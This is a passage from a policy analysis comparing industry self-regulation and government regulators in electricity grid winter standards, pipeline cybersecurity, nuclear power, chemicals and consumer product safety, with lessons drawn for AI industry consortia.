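In February 2011 a freeze disabled power plants and forced blackouts in Texas and the Southwest. Staff from FERC and NERC investigated, and in August their report recommended that plant owners prepare their equipment for winter. FERC could have ordered a standard then, as it later did after Metcalf, but it did not. Another cold spell strained the south-central grid in January 2018. A second staff report, in July 2019, led NERC to begin work on binding rules.

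These rules were not yet in force when a far worse storm reached Texas and neighbouring states in February 2021. More than 4.5 million people lost power and at least 210 died, according to FERC's *Order Approving Extreme Cold Weather Reliability Standard EOP-012-2 and Directing Modification* (2024). Operators deliberately disconnected customers to save the rest of the grid, in the largest controlled power cut in American history. That June, NERC filed its first winter rules, which required owners to have a cold-weather plan for each plant. FERC approved them in August, ten and a half years after the 2011 freeze.

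A stricter standard, EOP-012, was meant to ensure that plants could run at an extreme low temperature calculated from local weather records. NERC filed the first version in October 2022. Two months later, Winter Storm Elliott again knocked out a significant amount of generation. FERC's *Order Approving Extreme Cold Weather Reliability Standards EOP-011-3 and EOP-012-1* (2023), issued that February, approved the new standard and gave NERC until 16 February 2024 to improve it.

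Late in 2023, the industry voted down the revised draft. NERC's *Board Urges Action on Cold Weather Standard* (2023) reports that board chairman Ken DeFontes warned that NERC might miss the deadline, and that its staff asked for permission to hold another vote right after the holidays. NERC filed on the last possible day.

FERC approved this second version in June 2024 but found it inadequate. By then more than three years had passed since the Texas storm, and even the first version had not taken effect. The main weakness was an exemption for owners who declared that some constraint prevented them from protecting a plant against freezing. They could cite "reasonable cost" or "good business practices", which an auditor could hardly test. FERC ordered NERC to replace these terms with objective criteria and to check every exemption itself. It also wanted earlier deadlines for repairs, advance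 approval of any extension, and more frequent reviews of existing exemptions. FERC gave NERC nine months to make the changes, which it said were needed to deal fully with problems it had already identified in 2023.

In January 2025, NERC announced that the companies had again rejected the standard. The latest draft won 44.54% of the vote, about two points more than the previous one (NERC, 2025). The board then used Section 321 to have the standards committee prepare a text with help from NERC's staff and the industry. It opened the text to public comment for 45 days and planned to review it at a special meeting in March. The board had used the same section in August 2024 for a standard on solar plants, batteries and other equipment that connects to the grid through inverters (NERC, 2024). FERC extended the deadline for the winter standard from 27 March to 14 April 2025 (NERC, *FERC Orders/Rules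 2025*, 2025), and NERC filed on 10 April.

FERC approved this third version on 18 September 2025. Under NERC's timetable, it would have taken effect in January 2026, but FERC moved the date to 1 October so that the standard would apply that winter. FERC can therefore change a standard's start date, even though it cannot change the requirements.

The new text lists the permitted grounds for an exemption, and a compliance authority, usually one of NERC's regional partners, must approve each claim. An owner may still qualify because of cost if the work would make it retire a plant early without an acceptable replacement, or cancel an unfinished plant. The Union of Concerned Scientists and a council of regional grid operators called these two grounds subjective. FERC declined to order more changes in its *Order Approving Extreme Cold Weather Reliability Standard EOP-012-3 and Directing Data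 Collection* (2025), reasoning that the industry would now benefit more from certainty than from another small improvement. It instead required NERC to report every two years on how many exemptions owners claim and receive, and how those exemptions affect the grid. The first report was due by October 2026 and the last is due in October 2034.

The repair deadlines were also a compromise. When a plant fails in the cold, its owner must now correct the fault before the following December. Owners have up to three years to fix other plants with the same weakness, and FERC asked NERC to study whether that is too long. In early 2026 FERC was still collecting comments on the standard's paperwork, according to PolicyRisk's *FERC Revises Power Grid Rules to Battle Extreme Cold Snaps*.

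### Bargaining over a text that only one side can write

A regulator that cannot write the rule has to compare each draft with the rule already in force. Suppose a standard's strength runs from 0 to 100. The current standard is at 20, the companies with enough votes to block a draft would accept 30, and FERC wants 80. If FERC refuses a draft at 30, the standard stays at 20, so FERC gains by accepting. If FERC could write the standard itself, it could impose 80, and the companies would have to offer something close to that to keep control of the details.

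FERC has partly made up for this weakness by approving a draft and ordering a better one in the same decision, as it did in 2014, 2023 and 2024. In the example, it accepts 30 as the new minimum and asks for more, so the public gets some protection in the meantime. But the process is slow, and each new round on EOP-012 took about 15 months between approvals.

An order without a date leaves the companies free to go slowly, and the 150 outstanding directives suggest that many did. A deadline makes it obvious when NERC is late, and FERC can then act against NERC for disobeying an order. The winter ballots show that a deadline does little to change votes, but it did influence NERC's board, which the law requires to be independent of the companies NERC regulates. The board cited the March 2025 deadline and the importance of the standard as its two reasons for bypassing the ballot. In 2008 NERC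 had no comparable way to bypass a ballot, and the same kind of vote ended the project.

The contrast with Metcalf therefore owes something to the deadline, but not everything:

| | Physical security | Winter preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Event that exposed the risk | April 2013 | February 2011 |
| FERC's first order to write or improve a standard | March 2014 | February 2023 |
| First standard approved | November 2014 | August 2021 |
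| Months from event to first approval | 19 | 126 |

The physical security standard was also easier for the industry to accept. It applied only to critical transmission sites and let their owners choose how to protect them. Transmission owners can usually recover such costs through regulated charges, whereas many power plant owners sell into competitive markets and may have to absorb them. The winter standard applies to 1,314 generator owners, some of whom might close a plant rather than pay for the work.

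Even so, the companies' votes cannot explain why FERC waited so long to order a winter standard. Section 215 lets FERC order a standard whenever it considers this "appropriate", but no event, date or official finding obliges it to do so. FERC acted within weeks of the interviews and the senators' letter after Metcalf, but it left winter preparation voluntary for another decade after the 2011 freeze, although it had the same legal power and a report from its own staff.

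## Pipelines: a sector council, voluntary guidelines and the Colonial attack

American electricity companies have had to meet binding cybersecurity standards since 2008. The pipelines that supply many of their power plants with gas had no such standards until 2021, although the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) already had the authority to impose them. TSA, whose main work is screening airline passengers, relied on voluntary guidelines instead. Companies and government agencies discussed security through a system of councils.

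### Councils that write no rules

The federal government divides critical infrastructure into 16 sectors, including energy, water and transport. In many of them, owners and trade associations have formed a sector coordinating council, a standing body that organises and governs itself. Federal, state and local agencies sit on a matching government council. Pipeline operators have their own council within the transport sector and can also take part in one for oil and gas. When activists sabotaged pipelines in 2016, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) and four other federal bodies coordinated their response through the oil and gas council.

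Companies did not want to describe their weak points in public, but American law normally opens federal advisory committee meetings to everyone. In 2006 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes TSA, therefore set up the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC). This framework exempted the councils' meetings from federal transparency rules, as Smart Cities Dive explains.

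A sector council has much less power to lead an industry than FINRA or NERC, because it cannot make companies join, bind its members to rules or fine anyone. Regulating was never the pipeline council's job, so nobody could accuse it of failing to regulate.

### A power that nobody used

In 2007 Congress gave DHS 18 months to send pipeline operators security recommendations. Under the U.S. Code, binding regulations would follow only if the Secretary of Homeland Security "determines that regulations are appropriate". The law set no test or deadline for this decision.

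TSA issued its guidelines in 2011 and revised them in March 2018 with help from industry associations. The guidelines recommended that each operator adopt a security plan, regularly assess its vulnerabilities and protect the computers that control its valves and pumps. The government wrote the guidelines and companies decided how far to follow them, which is the reverse of the arrangement in electricity.

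Unlike the carmakers, pipeline operators faced an existing law, but nobody was threatening to use it. In the simple model, p was probably close to zero, however high the cost M of regulation was.

### What the auditors found in 2018

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. Its *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2018) shows that TSA's pipeline branch had 14 full-time staff in 2013, one in 2014 and six in each year from 2015 to 2018. More than 3,000 companies operate American pipelines, but TSA concentrated on the 100 most critical systems, which carry about 85% of the energy.

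TSA checked these systems through two kinds of voluntary review. In a corporate review, its staff examined a company's policies and procedures, and in a facility review they inspected its critical sites. TSA carried out no corporate reviews in the 2014 fiscal year, which officials blamed on a reorganisation and travel restrictions during federal budget cuts. The pace had recovered by 2018, when TSA completed 23 corporate reviews in ten months. It needed 46 to cover all 100 systems, so it was on course to review each company every two to three years, as it intended.

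A more serious flaw in the facility reviews was that each operator decided which of its own sites were critical. The operators of at least 34 of the 100 systems had named none, so TSA had no sites to inspect there. TSA's criteria were vague. One covered sites whose loss could "cause mass casualties", but TSA did not specify how many people that meant. An operator that wrote its own, clearer criteria found two more critical sites. Three of the ten operators GAO interviewed suspected that some companies were taking advantage of the vagueness. TSA officials replied that they had questioned such companies closely, and that these companies had reported enough spare capacity to manage without any single site.

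TSA was also using old information to decide which pipeline systems to review first. It had last ranked the systems by risk in 2014, using 2010 figures for how much fuel each carried, and its description of the method did not specifically account for cyberattacks. It had also gone five years without recording whether companies acted on the recommendations from its corporate reviews. GAO had asked TSA in 2010 to track the recommendations, and had closed the matter as resolved in 2012.

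Six of the ten operators and three of the five trade associations told GAO that TSA's reviewers might not know enough about cybersecurity to assess it fully. TSA was meant to oversee these companies and associations, so they had some interest in portraying the agency as unqualified. But TSA had no plan that identified the skills its pipeline staff needed, although it had a detailed staffing plan for screening airport passengers.

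Some evidence favoured the voluntary system. All ten operators said they had adopted the guidelines they considered applicable, and according to TSA no company had ever refused a review. However, GAO had chosen the ten to cover different kinds of pipeline, so their answers are weak evidence about the other companies. The Natural Gas Council, which represents five trade associations, defended the guidelines in Oil & Gas Journal's *GAO report calls for reforms in TSA’s pipeline security program* (2018), arguing that performance-based guidelines allowed the industry to stay ahead of new threats.

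DHS accepted all ten of GAO's recommendations but called the finding of "significant weaknesses" an "unfortunate mischaracterization", according to E&E News' *TSA’s oversight isn’t ensuring pipeline security, GAO reports*. GAO recommended ways to run the voluntary programme better, such as defining a critical site more clearly. It did not ask whether the programme should remain voluntary, and its findings did not oblige the Secretary to consider the question. *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (Russell, 2019), GAO's testimony to a House subcommittee in May 2019, repeated the warnings, but the guidelines stayed voluntary for another two years.

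### Three weeks from attack to directive

On 7 May 2021, Colonial Pipeline found ransomware (software that locks files until the victim pays) on its computers. For about a week, the company shut down 5,500 miles of pipeline that supplied fuel to the East Coast. Drivers rushed to fill their tanks, and many petrol stations in the Southeast ran dry.

TSA's first binding directive took effect on 28 May, three weeks after the attack. It required operators of critical pipelines to appoint a cybersecurity coordinator, report incidents to the government and assess their own weaknesses. A second directive in July required specific defences against ransomware and other attacks.

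TSA could act this quickly because it already had a suitable power that did not require the industry to draft anything. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2026), TSA used its authority to issue security directives in an emergency. It therefore did not have to publish a draft and wait for comments, as agencies normally must. It also did not need the Secretary's determination under the 2007 law, so nobody had to rule on whether the guidelines had failed.

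One successful attack does not prove that the guidelines were too weak, because the victim may not have followed them. The Congressional Research Service notes that TSA did not track which companies had adopted the guidelines, so the agency would have struggled to tell whether they were inadequate or companies had ignored them.

The response lag was about 29 months measured from GAO's December 2018 audit, and all but the last three weeks of it came before the attack. If the first public evidence was instead E&E News's May 2017 special report on TSA's weak oversight, the lag was about 48 months. Almost all of the delay came from judgment, since GAO had already detected the problem and TSA needed very little time to write a rule.

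### Why TSA rewrote its own rule

Operators soon complained that the second directive was too prescriptive. It specified which measures they had to take and by when, although their control systems differed. Measures that are routine on office computers can be difficult on the equipment that runs a pipeline, where even a software update may require stopping the flow.

TSA replaced the directive in July 2022 with a performance-based version, which set the results operators had to achieve and let them propose how to achieve them. For example, operators had to be able to keep a pipeline running safely after an attack on their office network, control access to critical systems, and monitor those systems for intruders. Each operator described its methods in a plan, which TSA had to approve. GAO reported in November 2024 that, according to TSA, the directives had been revised with feedback from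 the industry.

A lack of expertise at TSA may have contributed to the false start. Operators had doubted the agency's knowledge of cybersecurity in 2018, although it had enlarged its pipeline staff by the time it wrote the directive. Haste may also have contributed. The two causes are hard to separate because TSA skipped the comment period, when operators would normally have pointed out such problems.

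After the Metcalf attack, NERC drafted its physical security standard in about the same time that TSA took to issue its second directive after the Colonial attack. NERC's standard let each owner design its own plan from the start, but TSA took another year to adopt a similar approach. This does not show that the industry's version is better for the public, since companies also have a selfish reason to prefer flexible rules.

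Performance-based rules also require expertise. An inspector can check a list of required measures fairly mechanically, but TSA now had to judge whether each company's own plan would work.

### A permanent rule still in draft

Security directives are temporary, so TSA has to keep renewing them. On 7 November 2024, it proposed a permanent rule, *Enhancing Surface Cyber Risk Management*, that would cover 293 pipeline, rail and bus operators, including 115 pipeline systems and facilities. Pipeline operators would have to evaluate their cybersecurity every year, carry out a plan approved by TSA, have independent assessors test it and report incidents within 24 hours. TSA estimated that the rule would cost the 293 operators a total of $2.14 billion over ten years.

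The proposal kept the flexible approach of 2022. In January 2025, TSA's surface policy chief, Scott Gorton, told Inside Cybersecurity that the agency was open to "putting it in the hands of the operator" to explain how it would protect its systems (*TSA aims for harmonization in proposed surface transportation cyber rule*, 2025).

Comments closed in February 2025, but TSA had not finalised the rule by late June 2026, more than five years after the attack. President Trump has ordered agencies to reduce regulatory burdens, and the Congressional Research Service thinks this could delay the rule further or narrow its scope. Companies have also complained that rules from different parts of DHS overlap. A pipeline operator with a port terminal, for instance, could have to report the same incident under three sets of rules with different definitions and deadlines.

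Pipelines still have binding requirements despite the delay. PolicyRisk's *Pipeline Cyber Checks Updated by TSA* (2026) describes a January 2026 notice under which companies that TSA designates as critical must submit their cybersecurity plans for approval. An emergency measure has therefore been the main rule for years, and a future administrator could let it lapse more easily than a final regulation.

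### The councils lose their legal cover

In March 2025, Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem abolished CIPAC. DHS's *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025) cites an executive order on reducing the federal bureaucracy. The same notice ended the department's Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board.

Companies could still meet among themselves, but they no longer had the same protection when they spoke to government. Several industry representatives said their sectors had stopped discussing some sensitive subjects with federal agencies. The oil and gas sector stopped sharing the findings of its cybersecurity working group until DHS restored legal protections, according to *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a research institute in Washington. Pipeline operators' duty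 to report incidents came from TSA's directives and did not depend on CIPAC. But government lost the information that companies had been giving voluntarily, including their own analysis of their vulnerabilities.

Almost 16 months later, on 1 July 2026, DHS formally established a replacement, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI). It keeps the sector councils and adds councils for regions, industries that span several sectors, and problems that sectors share. It will last two years unless DHS renews it.

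The main change under ANCHOR-CI is that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), another part of DHS, approves proposed members and can appoint more. Under CIPAC, industries selected their own representatives. FDD thinks this could let CISA bring the right companies together faster, but warns that companies will share sensitive information only if they trust the selection process.

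Accounts of the legal protections differ. FDD says they are preserved, and CyberScoop reports that the new councils are exempt from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, the law on open meetings. Smart Cities Dive reports that ANCHOR-CI lacks CIPAC's liability protections, and quotes security officials from the health and water sectors who fear this will make companies hold back. Geller (2026) reported in *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* on 10 September that CISA was still setting up the new structure and preparing to hire about 250 people to rebuild its core teams.

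## Nuclear power and chemicals: industry bodies with and without a strong regulator behind them

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) has standards and inspectors, which the pipeline companies' council lacked. American nuclear utilities founded it in December 1979, nine months after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission had just urged the industry to set and police its own standards, in addition to stricter federal ones. American chemical manufacturers adopted a programme called Responsible Care ten years later, after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. Companies in both industries had learned that the public would judge them all by the worst among them.

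Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) draws on well over a hundred interviews. It describes appalling safety practices at nuclear plants before Three Mile Island and argues that INPO did much to change them afterwards. Rees calls the system "communitarian regulation", meaning that the companies hold one another to shared norms.

### How INPO inspects and grades plants

INPO sends a team of 15 to 20 people to each plant about every two years. Some members work for other utilities, so they can take good ideas back to their own companies as well as find faults. The team examines operations, maintenance, training and safety culture, and watches operators practise on a simulator. According to its *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), INPO measures plants against objectives that often exceed federal requirements. An evaluation takes five or six weeks, about two of them on site.

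INPO grades each plant from 1, for excellent, to 5, for a "substantially reduced" margin of safety. It keeps the grades from the public and gives each one privately to the utility's chief executive. Once a year, INPO's president also reveals every site's grade to all the chief executives in a closed room, and anyone whose plant has a 4 must explain why on the spot. Around 2010, about 40% of sites had a 1, and between 10% and 15% had a 3 or 4.

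If a company still doesn't respond, INPO can take the matter to the company's board of directors and finally suspend its membership. As of 2007, INPO had never suspended a member. Suspension would hurt a company mainly by making insurance harder to get. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by the utilities, covers plant damage, decontamination and interruptions in output. NEIL may read INPO's reports at INPO's office, and it charges highly rated plants less. A utility that left INPO would have to show NEIL that it had arranged equivalent oversight, and none has tried.

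Insurance can also make a company less careful, because someone else pays for part of the damage. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*, argues that insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's monitoring outweighs this effect. Trout, who works for an AI insurer, thinks a specialised mutual covering a few large developers against catastrophes would have the best chance of achieving this in frontier AI. NEIL has an advantage because INPO has already done much of the monitoring.

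### What INPO leaves to the regulator

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects nuclear plants and can close them. It enforces a legal minimum from the start rather than waiting for the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to fail, so its role is not strictly residual. INPO tries to get companies to exceed that minimum.

INPO and the NRC cooperate but keep their inspections separate. INPO tells the NRC about general trends, and the NRC can observe some of INPO's work. INPO does not routinely give the NRC its plant evaluations, but it encourages plants to let the NRC read them. If INPO finds a defect that federal rules require the company to report, INPO must make sure the NRC learns of it.

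American plants improved a great deal under this arrangement. In the early 1980s a typical plant produced 63% of its maximum output and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. INPO reported in 2007 that the median plant produced over 91% and that most plants had no automatic shutdowns. Workers' radiation doses and industrial accident rates had both fallen by a factor of seven. These figures do not separate INPO's contribution from the NRC's or from the utilities' own interest in keeping plants running.

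There were also serious lapses. In 2002, after about two decades of evaluating plants, INPO had to warn all its members about damage to the reactor vessel head at the Davis-Besse plant, which it blamed partly on a weak safety culture.

### Peach Bottom

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania belonged to the Philadelphia Electric Company. In January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, sent a committee of the company's board a letter recounting INPO's dealings with the plant. Austin (1988) forwarded the letter to the NRC on the company's behalf.

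INPO's inspectors found "clear evidence of declining performance" in December 1984 and told the company's two top executives. The inspectors returned early, in December 1985, and gave the plant a rating of 5. Pate wrote to the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low". Management was so defensive at the next meeting that he sent another letter. In April 1986 he met the two executives privately to discuss a recent error with the control rods, which regulate the nuclear reaction.

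The NRC was worried too. In a June 1986 report, it criticised "sloppy work practices" and complacency, and in November its chairman met the chief executive privately. According to the NRC, its inspectors had also caught an operator being inattentive in the control room on one earlier occasion.

The company responded, at least on paper. It adopted an improvement programme in 1985 and a more comprehensive one after meeting NRC officials in August 1986, and it reorganised its nuclear management at the end of that year. INPO re-evaluated the plant in October 1986 and raised its grade to 4.

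On 24 March 1987 the NRC received information that operators were sleeping on duty, and seven days later it ordered the plant to shut down. According to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987), one or more control room staff had periodically slept or been inattentive for at least five months, and shift supervisors either knew or should have known. The practice therefore began no later than about the time INPO improved the grade. INPO had noticed weak supervision of the operators during that visit, but a large team on a scheduled visit is unlikely to find operators asleep at night.

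INPO's warnings began 27 months before the shutdown, but they were confidential, so the response lag can't be measured from public evidence in the usual way. Once the NRC had specific evidence of dangerous conduct, it acted within a week.

Some accounts give INPO part of the credit for the order. King and Lenox, whose study of the chemical industry is discussed below, write that INPO twice gave the NRC its assessment of a plant and that one of these cases ended in a shutdown. If they mean Peach Bottom, the NRC's notice does not support them, since it mentions only the information received on 24 March. The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Plant Ordered Closed* also reported that the NRC had acted on a tip.

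Even the shutdown did not change the company's attitude immediately. INPO formed a panel of five industry advisers at the company's request, but the company sent the NRC a recovery plan in August 1987 without properly consulting them. Pate told the board's committee that the plan might satisfy the NRC but that any improvements would probably not last, because the underlying problems were at headquarters. In September the company told the NRC's commissioners that the problems were mainly at the plant, but they rejected this explanation. INPO put the plant back in category 5 the same month. When INPO's team presented more criticism in October, the company's chief executive asked, in effect, whether they realised that it had just reorganised.

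INPO later asked for Pate's letter to be made public, and several top executives lost their jobs. The NRC proposed a $1.25 million fine in its *Order and Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalty* (1988). Two years after the shutdown, the commissioners voted 3 to 0 to let the plant restart (Los Angeles Times, *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*).

INPO noticed the decline early and correctly traced it to headquarters, but it could not make the company act. The NRC's criticism worked no better until the agency used its power to stop the plant from earning money.

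### Responsible Care

Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. Nash observes that trade associations have adopted environmental codes only in industries that the public considers unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, which later became the American Chemistry Council, made Responsible Care a condition of membership in 1989.

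The programme had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them. The codes required companies to have certain procedures, but not to achieve particular results. A company had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but chose its own target and could satisfy the wording by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress every year and its chief executive signed the result, but nobody outside the company had to check it. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members but had not expelled anyone for breaking the codes, and antitrust law limited the penalties it could impose.

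King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether an industry body could improve its members' behaviour without formal penalties. Some scholars expected shame, new norms and the exchange of good practices to be enough. Others expected companies to join for the reputation and then do little.

The study covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 chemical firms from 1987 to 1996, including three years before the programme began. The programme had 130 participating firms in 1990 and 160 by 1996. Participants tended to be large and owned about a third of the facilities.

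The emissions data came from the Toxic Release Inventory, a public register to which American factories must report their releases. A pound of one chemical can be far more dangerous than a pound of another, so King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity. Each chemical's weight was 1 divided by the number of pounds at which a company must report an accidental spill. So 100 pounds of emissions count as 100 if the threshold is one pound, but as 0.02 if it is 5,000 pounds, as it is for isopropyl alcohol.

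They then estimated how much a facility of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally emit in each year. A facility's relative performance was the standardised difference between its actual and predicted emissions. They averaged these scores across each firm's facilities, giving more weight to larger ones, and looked at how the average changed from year to year.

Firms with high emissions for their size and branch of the industry were more likely to be members of the programme. In the main analysis, members also improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox then compared each firm with itself over time, which removes any permanent differences between firms, and found no significant effect of membership. But this second test can detect an effect only in firms that joined or left during the period, and few did. King and Lenox therefore hesitated to conclude that the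 programme made members worse. They were more confident that it had not made them improve faster than non-members.

The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, so a member could truthfully advertise large reductions. But improvement sped up after 1990 only among non-members. Responsible Care might have contributed to this by drawing public attention to the firms outside it, in which case comparing members with non-members would miss part of its benefit.

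The study's models also explained only a small part of the variation between firms, partly because emissions tend to fall suddenly when a plant installs new equipment. Members may have reported their releases more carefully than non-members, which would have made them look dirtier. The study did not measure worker accidents or unexpected releases, although accidents like Bhopal were much of the reason for the programme.

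### The industry's reply

The association later changed the programme. An industry representative quoted in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) said that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that the industry had added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. Outside checks addressed one of the main weaknesses King and Lenox had identified. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King cites a federal report that credited their research with directly helping the programme achieve its promise.

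Better checks do not necessarily lower emissions. Lenox followed up the original research in 2002 and told the Duke Chronicle that the industry had become cleaner mainly because of public pressure and greater efficiency. In *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, Lenox (2004) drew on two more studies of Responsible Care, both from 2003, and still counted free riding and the entry of poor performers among the main obstacles to self-regulation. Those studies came too soon after the reform to test its effect. The 2000 finding therefore applies to the original programme, which had no outside checks, and not to the certified version.

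### Did the regulator make the difference?

King and Lenox compared their result with INPO's record and suggested an explanation. They borrowed a phrase from Rees, who had called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", and proposed that self-regulation may need penalties from well-informed outsiders. But the two programmes differed in many other ways:

| | INPO | Responsible Care in the 1990s |
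|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Every nuclear operator (27 members in 2007) | About 160 of some 1,500 firms |
| Standard | Detailed objectives for plant performance | Management practices, with targets set by each firm |
| Checks | Visiting teams about every two years | Annual self-assessment |
| Peer pressure | Chief executives see one another's grades | Leading firms urge others on at meetings |
| Insurance | Insurer reads evaluations and requires equivalent oversight | No comparable link |
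| Outside enforcement | NRC can close a plant | No outside body enforced the codes |

Any of these differences could help explain why INPO did better. Nuclear plants are also easier to inspect, because there are few of them and their designs are similar, whereas the chemical industry makes thousands of products by different methods. Utilities in INPO's early years faced little competition, so they had less to lose by sharing information. The outcomes are not directly comparable, because the nuclear figures measure the operation of reactors and the chemical figures measure routine pollution.

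The Environmental Protection Agency regulated the chemical industry's pollution and collected the data that King and Lenox used, but it did not check whether companies followed the Responsible Care codes.

Both industries relied on peer pressure, but nuclear executives knew from independent inspections which of their colleagues were doing badly, while chemical executives mostly had to rely on what companies said about themselves. INPO might therefore have outperformed Responsible Care even with a weaker regulator, which makes the regulator's effect hard to isolate.

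Peach Bottom is better evidence for the regulator's importance because we can compare the same company before and after the regulator stepped in. INPO had already inspected and graded the plant and appealed to executives, but the decisive change came when the NRC closed it in March 1987. However, Peach Bottom is famous because INPO's private criticism failed there. When such criticism works, the plant improves and outsiders may never find out, so the known cases probably make INPO look less effective on its own than it is.

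Critics also dispute that the NRC was strong. POGO's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who* (1996), from a group that campaigns against government misconduct, quotes an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself". The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers* describes a second case at Peach Bottom, in which security officers slept on duty and management again tolerated it. The group compared the NRC's mild response in 2008 unfavourably with a fine for an overdue library book. The NRC had closed the plant for the same kind of misconduct in 1987, so a company could not infer from the agency's legal powers how severely it would react.

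The evidence from nuclear power and chemicals is consistent with the claim that self-regulation needs a strong regulator, but cannot prove it. It somewhat better supports the narrower claim that an industry body with good inspectors may still need someone else to deal with a member that refuses to listen.

### Lessons for AI industry bodies

*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025), an Oxford study, draws four lessons for AI from nuclear power and four from aviation. It makes five recommendations to AI industry consortia, including the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, and two to national regulators. Its central argument is that consortia can use firms' own expertise and resources to address new risks without placing excessive burdens on the firms.

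Simpson and colleagues chose two industries in which consortia had been "key to improving safety outcomes". This is a sensible way to find practices worth copying, but it gives little evidence of how often industry bodies fail. Responsible Care, at least in its first decade, would have been a less encouraging model. AI developers could join a similar programme, describe their own procedures as adequate and gain a better reputation without becoming any safer.

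The Frontier Model Forum has also cited aviation and nuclear energy as industries that learned to share safety information when the stakes were high. It considers frontier AI to be at an early stage of building channels for this and wants to design them well from the start. INPO's practice of circulating lessons without naming the plant is one possible model. At Peach Bottom, though, more sharing among the main parties would have helped little, because INPO, the NRC and the company's own executives all knew that the plant was performing badly at least nine months before it closed.

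## Consumer products: an agency that must show voluntary standards have failed

The NRC could set safety rules for reactors regardless of how good the industry's own standards were. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which regulates most household goods in the United States, can't do the same. If companies have adopted a voluntary standard for a hazard, CPSC must show that the standard doesn't work before it can issue a rule. The SEC can rewrite a FINRA rule, and FERC can order a new grid standard, without first proving that the industry has failed. This arguably makes CPSC's role the strictest residual role in American law.

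### What CPSC has to prove

Under section 7 of the *Consumer Product Safety Act*, its founding statute, CPSC "shall rely upon" a voluntary standard whenever compliance with it would eliminate or adequately reduce the risk and companies are likely to comply substantially. The section gives no number for "adequately" or "substantially". Private organisations such as UL and ASTM International publish many of these standards, usually after a ballot of manufacturers and other interested parties.

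Most of the procedure in the U.S. Code dates from 1981. CPSC may begin with an advance notice, in which it must invite companies to submit an existing standard or a plan to write or improve one. It must then help them carry out the plan. If they produce a standard that meets both conditions, CPSC must end its proceeding.

Otherwise CPSC can issue a rule, but only if it finds:

- that the rule, including its start date, is reasonably necessary to reduce an unreasonable risk of injury;
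- that the rule is in the public interest;
- that any voluntary standard in use is unlikely to reduce the risk adequately, or that companies are unlikely to follow it;
- that the benefits bear a reasonable relationship to the costs;
- that the rule is the least burdensome one that would adequately reduce the risk.

CPSC must also publish an analysis of costs, benefits and alternatives. Companies and consumers then have 60 days to challenge the rule in a federal appeals court, which can uphold it only if "substantial evidence" supports the findings, according to the U.S. Code.

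A rule can fail on any one of these five findings. If CPSC had a 90% chance of defending each one, independently of the others, it would defend all five only about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). As in the carmakers' bargain, an industry will spend less to avoid a rule that is less likely to come.

### Table saws

On a table saw, the user pushes wood into a spinning blade that sticks up through a flat surface. SawStop, a system that stops the blade when it touches flesh, was invented in 1999, according to Woodworking Network's *CPSC drops plan to require table saw safety devices*. The blade carries a small electrical signal that changes when a person touches it, and the change triggers a brake. On 15 April 2003, Stephen Gass and others associated with the SawStop company petitioned CPSC to require this kind of protection on all table saws.

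CPSC took eight and a half years to publish an advance notice. By then, its own study of 2007 and 2008 had found about 67,300 medically treated blade injuries a year, including about 11 amputations a day. CPSC estimated that these injuries cost $2.36 billion a year.

From January 2010, a voluntary UL standard required new table saws to have an improved, modular blade guard. CPSC's *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023) presents evidence that this was not enough. Hospital emergency departments treated an estimated 30,100 blade injuries in 2010 and 30,000 in 2021, with no significant trend in between. Users often took the guard off to see the blade better or to make certain cuts. The Power Tool Institute, the manufacturers' association, reported that over half of the injured users whose saws came with the new guard had removed it.

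The Power Tool Institute still thought the voluntary process was working. It cited CPSC's survey of injuries in 2017, in which saws with the old type of guard were about seven times as risky as those with the new one. If that were right, replacing half of all saws with ones that had the new guard should have cut the injury rate by about 43%. CPSC said saws with the new guard had become the majority, yet the rate was 34.7 injuries per 10,000 saws in 2010, 39.1 in 2020 and 29.9 in 2021. CPSC trusted the trend more than the survey, although it had not checked whether people were using their saws differently. It also argued that tens of thousands of injuries a year were an unreasonable risk with either guard.

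UL held ballots in 2015 and 2016 on proposals to add blade-stopping technology to its standard. CPSC's staff supported both, but both failed. In May 2017 CPSC proposed its own rule, under which a saw could cut no more than 3.5 mm into a test probe that approached the blade at one metre per second. CPSC based this limit on UL's finding that cuts deeper than 4 mm tend to need more than simple treatment, and subtracted half a millimetre for the outer layer of skin. Manufacturers could use any technology that passed the test.

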